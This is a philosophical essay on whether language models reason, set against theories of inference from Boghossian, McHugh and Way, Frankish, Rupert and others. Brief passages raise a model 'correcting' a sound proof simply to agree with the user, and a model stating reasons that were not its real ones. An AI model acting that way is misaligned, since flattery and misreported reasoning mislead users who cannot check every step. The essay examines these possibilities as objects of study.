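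The model in the example writes "so", which Boghossian regards as a sign that a person takes one thing to support another. It is a much weaker sign in a language model, which could write "so" merely because that word often comes next in proofs. The correction is better evidence, because the model wrote that a particular step failed to support the conclusion and then replaced that step. Researchers could test whether the remark about 3 + 5 made a difference by deleting it and seeing whether the model still rewrites the proof.

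Boghossian excludes machines anyway, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. At best, he writes, we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This is a weak argument about new kinds of machine, because whether we should hold something responsible presumably depends on what it can do. His requirement of control, that a reasoner must have been able to reason differently if it had thought that desirable, is more useful. The model can certainly produce a different proof on request, but whether it can find one desirable is as hard to establish as whether it reasons.

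### Achilles and the tortoise

The taking condition runs into a problem that Lewis Carroll described in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll used an example from geometry, but the rain works too. The tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet. It then asks why it has to accept that the streets are wet. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise:

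If it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet.

The tortoise accepts this as well, and asks why it must now accept the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth to connect those four, and he never finishes. If taking premises to support a conclusion means believing another premise, then nobody can infer anything.

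Boghossian replies that taking guides the inference without being a premise in it. A tennis player, for example, intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes, she plays the shot without first deducing which one her intention requires. A second regress arises if people have to work out that their premises support a conclusion, since that would take an earlier inference. Boghossian thinks that in basic cases they instead have a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

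McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, find this incomplete. A detective seems to work out from general knowledge about fingerprints that prints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it, which would bring the regress back. Calling this belief an intuition helps in one way, because an intuition may not need its own justification. But it still isn't clear how having the intuition gets anyone to draw the conclusion, unless it serves as a further premise.

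Carroll's regress applies to machines as well as people. Like Achilles, a program that stored all its rules as sentences and had no mechanism for acting on them would never reach a conclusion. It needs a mechanism that takes it from the premises to the conclusion without consulting another sentence. Soar does this by firing a rule, and a language model does it by running a forward pass that produces the next token.

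### Do children and animals reason?

The taking condition also seems to demand too much. In one of Boghossian's examples, Jack is looking for Jill in a game of hide-and-seek and sees her bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks she wouldn't have left it there if she were behind that tree, so he concludes that she is behind another. Jack seems to be reasoning, but he may be too young to have any concept of a premise supporting a conclusion.

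Boghossian thinks children acquire a simple version of the concept early. They learn to tell appearance from reality at about three or four, and they understand "so" when they are quite young. He admits that this is a conjecture and that he doesn't know the research.

Boghossian is willing to say that animals don't reason. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued that the piping plover does. This bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing it for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines new information with old according to what the information is about. Boghossian answers that the depressive's thoughts also depend on what they are about, and that it is hard to see how the plover could have chosen to do otherwise.

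The chimpanzees that gave up the rattling box are a harder case. They responded to the loss of support for a belief, which is close to what taking is supposed to involve, but this doesn't prove that they thought about support.

Cameron Buckner's account, as Gottlieb and colleagues describe it, includes animals from the start. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kick, but the lions in one reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. In Buckner's view, a lioness who recognises such a situation by its similarity to earlier ones is making a simple inference, and no sharp line separates this from association. By that standard, the model may well have reasoned when it recognised a familiar fault in its proof. Many trained networks that classify by similarity would also come close to qualifying, so Buckner's account makes it much less remarkable to say that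 a machine reasons.

### Reasoning without thoughts about support

Several other philosophers have rejected the taking condition. Wright (2012) recommends dropping it and comparing inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge we normally think people get by inference.

Still, the taking condition seems partly right, because it would be very odd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while also judging that horoscopes are no guide to test results. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), by Ulf Hlobil, proposes that a theory of inference must explain this oddity but need not satisfy the taking condition. McHugh and Way think a weaker condition explains it. In inferring, people treat the premises as supporting the conclusion, which means only that they use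 the premises in a way that would be appropriate if the premises did support it. This commits them to the premises supporting the conclusion, just as believing something commits them to its consequences, most of which they have never thought about.

The model wrote that its first proof covered only equal numbers, so it would have been odd to offer that proof as its final answer. It rewrote the proof instead, which was at least consistent with its criticism.

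In *What is Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2017) add a positive account. They think that reasoning has an aim, which for beliefs is to get at the truth, and that an activity counts as reasoning only if this aim regulates it. Following rules isn't enough, because a rule can serve a different aim. Someone terrified of spiders might drop any thought that a spider is nearby, as a rule, in order to stay calm. In this respect reasoning is more like building a house than playing chess, since someone can play chess without trying to win, but an activity that has nothing to do with providing shelter isn't building a house.

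To avoid another regress, McHugh and Way don't require a reasoner to think about the aim. It is enough for the reasoner's habits to be sensitive to it. Consider this fallacy:

If Jane had a beer, there are none left.

There are none left.

So Jane had a beer.

Someone might often reason like this. But once they see that it can lead from truth to falsehood (somebody else might have drunk the last one), they will stop, at least while they keep that in mind. *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, which criticises the account, describes people as having dispositions to draw certain conclusions, and higher-order dispositions that change those dispositions when they lead away from the truth.

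The proof fits this account better than Boghossian's, because the model stopped using one letter for two numbers once it had written down why that was wrong. The account suggests asking next for a proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd, to see whether the model uses two letters from the start. It also suggests telling the model that its second proof contains a mistake. If the model "corrects" the sound proof as readily as the faulty one, its aim looks more like agreeing with the user than getting things right.

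A model could pass both tests without meeting the full definition, since McHugh and Way say they are describing conscious reasoning by a whole person. But the testable part of their account doesn't mention consciousness.

In *Inferential transitions* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum propose that basic inference is a step from one language-like representation to another under a rule built into the mind's architecture. The rule responds to form, so it applies equally to thoughts about black chairs and brown couches. It can be a bad rule, and the system can misapply it. A thinker who has such a rule already takes the premises to support the conclusion, at least implicitly. Richer inferences are those the thinker is also disposed to endorse.

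On this view, the second proof alone is weak evidence that the model inferred anything. The model might contain a general rule against using one letter for two independent quantities, or it might only have learned what proofs about odd numbers look like. Testing it on unfamiliar subjects would help, but researchers would also have to look inside the network, because a system can behave as if it had a rule without having one.

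### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first considering what to do and then doing it. Considering is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly, so if the idea were right, they would first have to consider how to consider, and nobody could ever begin.

McHugh and Way find a similar regress in one argument for the taking condition. Suppose people infer in order to reach the truth, and must therefore believe that each inference will help them reach it. They would then have to reason from this aim and this belief to the decision to make the inference. If all reasoning has an aim, that reasoning would require earlier reasoning of the same kind, and so on.

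Deliberation has to rest on steps that aren't deliberate. Someone multiplying 38 by 7 might decide to start with 30 × 7, but doesn't usually deliberate about whether 3 × 7 is 21. Even if they work that out by adding 7 three times, they eventually rely on steps they don't deliberate about.

Human reasoning is ultimately made up of automatic steps, so being made up of automatic steps can't rule out reasoning in a language model. Critics often argue that it does, because the model only ever produces the next token and each token comes from an automatic forward pass. They can still claim that the model has the wrong kind of automatic steps, perhaps because a person who thinks of a number, such as 21, understands what it means and the model doesn't, but that is a different objection and needs its own evidence.

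Ryle's argument doesn't show that any machine reasons, since a washing machine also goes through a series of automatic steps. If reasoning consists of such steps, whether a series of them counts as reasoning depends on how and why the thinker connects them.

### Frankish's virtual mind

The philosopher Keith Frankish proposes one way of connecting them in *The Mind-Technology Problem*, edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito (2021). He thinks dual-process theorists have left out the mechanism of deliberate thinking. They say that it uses working memory but don't explain what manipulates its contents. It is also hard to see why evolution would have produced a separate, general-purpose reasoning system when our ancestors mostly faced specific problems.

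In his account, people think deliberately with their automatic processes, by giving themselves things to react to, and have no separate system for it. Long division on paper breaks a problem we can't solve at a glance into small ones we can. We see that seven minus two is five and write it down, which gives us the next small problem. Talking to oneself works the same way. Someone who asks aloud "Where did I leave the remote?" hears the question as if another person had asked it, and an answer may come to mind. People can also do this silently, or with mental pictures, as when they count the windows in their house by imagining walking through the rooms.

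Frankish offers several reasons why such tricks should help. Parts of the mind that have no direct connection can share information by putting it into words. A question also makes some memories more likely to surface, and these bring up further ones. He suggests that people first questioned and advised each other, then themselves, at first aloud and later silently. Children seem to go through similar stages. He calls the result a virtual mind because it resembles an operating system running on the brain's hardware, though it consists of habits people learn from those around them.

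The idea of automatic steps connected by a memory is familiar from Soar. Frankish adds the idea that people act as agents, producing each sentence or picture on purpose because they want to solve the problem. They needn't be aware of their reasons, just as someone can walk home without thinking about why.

The proof followed the same cycle. The model wrote a line, the line became part of the input for its next passes, and those passes produced an objection to it. It is less clear whether the model wrote the line on purpose. R1-Zero's long reasoning developed because it led to more rewards, which doesn't by itself mean that the model wants to solve problems. But if unreflective actions like walking count as intentional, the standard may not be very high. A model would partly meet it by writing more when a problem was hard, stopping when it was done and changing course when the goal changed.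 Reasoning models do some of this, though they also sometimes write less as puzzles get harder.

Frankish thought that trying to program general intelligence directly would be doing things in the wrong order, since the virtual mind needs a set of automatic abilities to run on. He thought engineers would do better to build creatures with goals, social instincts, senses and a means of communication, and then encourage them to question each other and eventually themselves. He expected this process to resemble a long childhood.

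Developers have since taken a shortcut by training language models on a vast amount of text in which people had already explained, argued and corrected themselves, and then rewarding the models for reasoning that led to right answers. The models acquired many of the habits that Frankish describes without first living together as a society. This supports his idea that culture can supply the methods of deliberate thinking, but counts against his forecast that the machines would have to develop much of that culture themselves. The training may also have left out the goals that come before these habits in people and that his account requires for agency.

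### Does science need a personal level?

Rupert doubts that there is a personal level, at least as far as cognitive science is concerned. Many philosophers assume that we know in advance that people perceive, believe and decide, and that science has to explain how the brain makes this possible. Rupert replies that scientists try to find the best model of their data. He knows of no case in which they chose a worse model because it fitted what philosophers say about persons.

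The models also don't divide into two levels. The global workspace appears in the same diagrams as the unconscious processing of sights and sounds. Rupert accepts that beliefs may exist, and thinks that if they do, they will be found alongside the mechanisms philosophers call sub-personal. He allows that research might one day reveal two distinct levels, but he sees little sign of them so far.

If Rupert is right, researchers should ask whether the best explanation of the correction to the proof includes a state that works like a judgment that the step is invalid. On his view, it makes little sense to ask whether the correction came from the model itself or only from its parts. Researchers could look for a representation of the fault inside the network, suppress it and see whether the model still corrects the proof. This would be the same kind of experiment as those on look-ahead in chess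 networks.

Rupert's argument is about what scientists need, but people also use the personal level for other purposes. A court deciding whether someone acted deliberately, for example, can't wait for a complete model of the brain. Rupert leaves open whether the distinction is useful outside science.

### Recent arguments about language models

Philosophers writing about inference in language models in 2025 and 2026 disagree partly because they mean different things by "inference". *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models, such as GPT-4, are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning about a wide range of subjects. Its standard for reasoning is deliberately modest. A model has to deal with many topics, such as causes, logic and mathematics, and do more than repeat what it has memorised. The paper notes that even choosing which memorised text to repeat can be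 a hard problem of inference. A model's proof meets this standard if the model can also handle less familiar proofs.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current state, here the text so far, and assigns a probability to every state that could come next. It concludes that "reasoning" in language models is not meaningfully different from statistical inference. That reasonably describes how the model produces text. But by Ryle's argument, calling each step statistical doesn't settle whether a long series of them amounts to reasoning.

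*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a similar view of the mechanism but stresses how models differ from people. Someone who sees smoke infers a real fire. A model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire" because the two words often occur together. Its output can look like abduction (inferring the best explanation) because the texts it learned from contain people's explanations. The paper doesn't claim that models have literal beliefs.

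In 2024, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that language models don't think. As Gottlieb and colleagues present the argument, if language models think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct. But if they think, they reason from premises about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world, so they aren't rational.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework still accepts that the pupil made an inference. Being irrational means inferring badly, which is still thinking. Likewise, the fault in the model's first proof is no evidence that it wasn't reasoning.

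Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think, they only associate. The researchers distinguish association from inference by what can change a transition from one thought to another. An associative fear of dogs may fade after many harmless meetings with dogs, but an argument about how rarely dogs bite won't remove it. An inference can change as soon as the thinker gets a good reason. Gottlieb and colleagues claim that only the methods that work on associations can change how a model gets from one thought to the next.

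The corrected proof seems to be a counterexample, because the model changed its argument as soon as 3 + 5 came up. A defender could reply that the remark only gave the model a different text to continue, and that the model might be just as likely to write k twice in the next conversation. That objection is fair when applied to the model's weights, but much weaker when applied to the model and its text together.

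### Who would be the reasoner?

If there was reasoning in the proof, at least three things could have done it. The network is the obvious candidate. But the same network may be running thousands of conversations at once, and in another of them it may be defending the faulty proof. It would then accept and reject the same argument at the same time. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish the underlying model from its many instances. They write mostly about the model, but hope that their argument doesn't depend on that choice. The choice does seem to matter for the proof, because only the instance in this conversation found the mistake.

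A second possibility is that the reasoner is the character the network plays. Companies train their models to write as an assistant with a name and a fairly steady manner, and this assistant is the "I" in "I made a mistake". A character can have consistent opinions even if the network can also write as someone who disagrees. But in a detective novel, the novelist has to work out the solution to the crime, not the detective. Unlike the detective, the assistant seems to have no author thinking behind it, so it may be a reasoner in its own right or only a style of writing.

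The third candidate is the network together with the text it has written. Frankish mentions that the physicist Richard Feynman objected when someone called his notes a record of his work, insisting that he did the work on the paper. This applies even more to a language model, which would have nothing left to correct if someone deleted its first attempt and everything computed from it.

We usually still say that Feynman did the reasoning, with the help of paper, because he had aims and memories apart from what he wrote down. A language model has less apart from its text. Its weights contain general abilities, but only the text contains the problem it is working on and its progress so far.

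Suppose one network writes the faulty proof and the user then switches to a different network, which finds the mistake. If the reasoner is the network, this resembles a colleague checking someone's work. If the reasoner is the network together with its text, the user has replaced a large part of a single reasoner halfway through. If it is the character, the number of reasoners may depend on whether both networks play the same assistant. These problems rarely arise with people, because each person has one brain and one continuing set of memories.

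When we ask whether a machine thinks deliberately, we should usually consider the network together with its text, since the combination takes the steps, stores the results and corrects them. That doesn't make the combination a person. For other purposes, such as deciding who should fix a recurring mistake, the network alone or the company that trained it may matter more.

### What follows from saying that a machine reasons

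Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan warned in 2020 that machines don't have the fast and slow thinking that dual-process models describe in people, but that the comparison affects how people build, regulate and use machines. Engineers may try to imitate the two kinds of thinking, and designers may make a machine appear to use one of them. For example, a program could pause before giving an answer it already has, and users might trust the answer more because it seems considered. The name "System One", which TypeSafe AI gave its one-pass model, and on-screen words such as "thinking" can have a similar effect. Such wording may correctly indicate how much computation a system uses, but users can easily take it to mean that the system has weighed the reasons.

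Saying that a machine reasons suggests at least three further things about it, each of which needs different evidence. One is that we can criticise it as irrational. Anyone can call the first proof invalid without supposing that the model is a thinker, just as a doctor can call someone's digestion poor. But calling the model irrational implies that it reasons, because only something that makes inferences can make bad ones. It is therefore inconsistent to describe language models as irrational and also deny that they think.

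Another claim is that we can believe the reasons a machine gives. The experiments on faithfulness and on people's invented explanations showed that a reasoner can misstate its own reasons. A proof is a special case because a reader can check every line, so it doesn't matter whether the model found the result that way. When a model recommends a product or a medical treatment, the reader often can't check everything, so it matters much more whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

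Responsibility requires the most. On Boghossian's account, the thinker must have had control over the reasoning, and nothing in the proof shows that the model had such control. Mark Richard, whose view Boghossian criticises, thinks people can be responsible for a conclusion they reached automatically, because they can decide whether to keep it. Boghossian compares this to a head of quality control, who didn't make the products but is responsible for letting the faulty ones through. The comparison fits fairly well for people who use a model. A mathematician who publishes its proof is responsible for checking it, whether or not the model reasoned. Telling the model about a mistake can improve the rest of the conversation but normally doesn't change its weights, so making the correction last is up to the developers.
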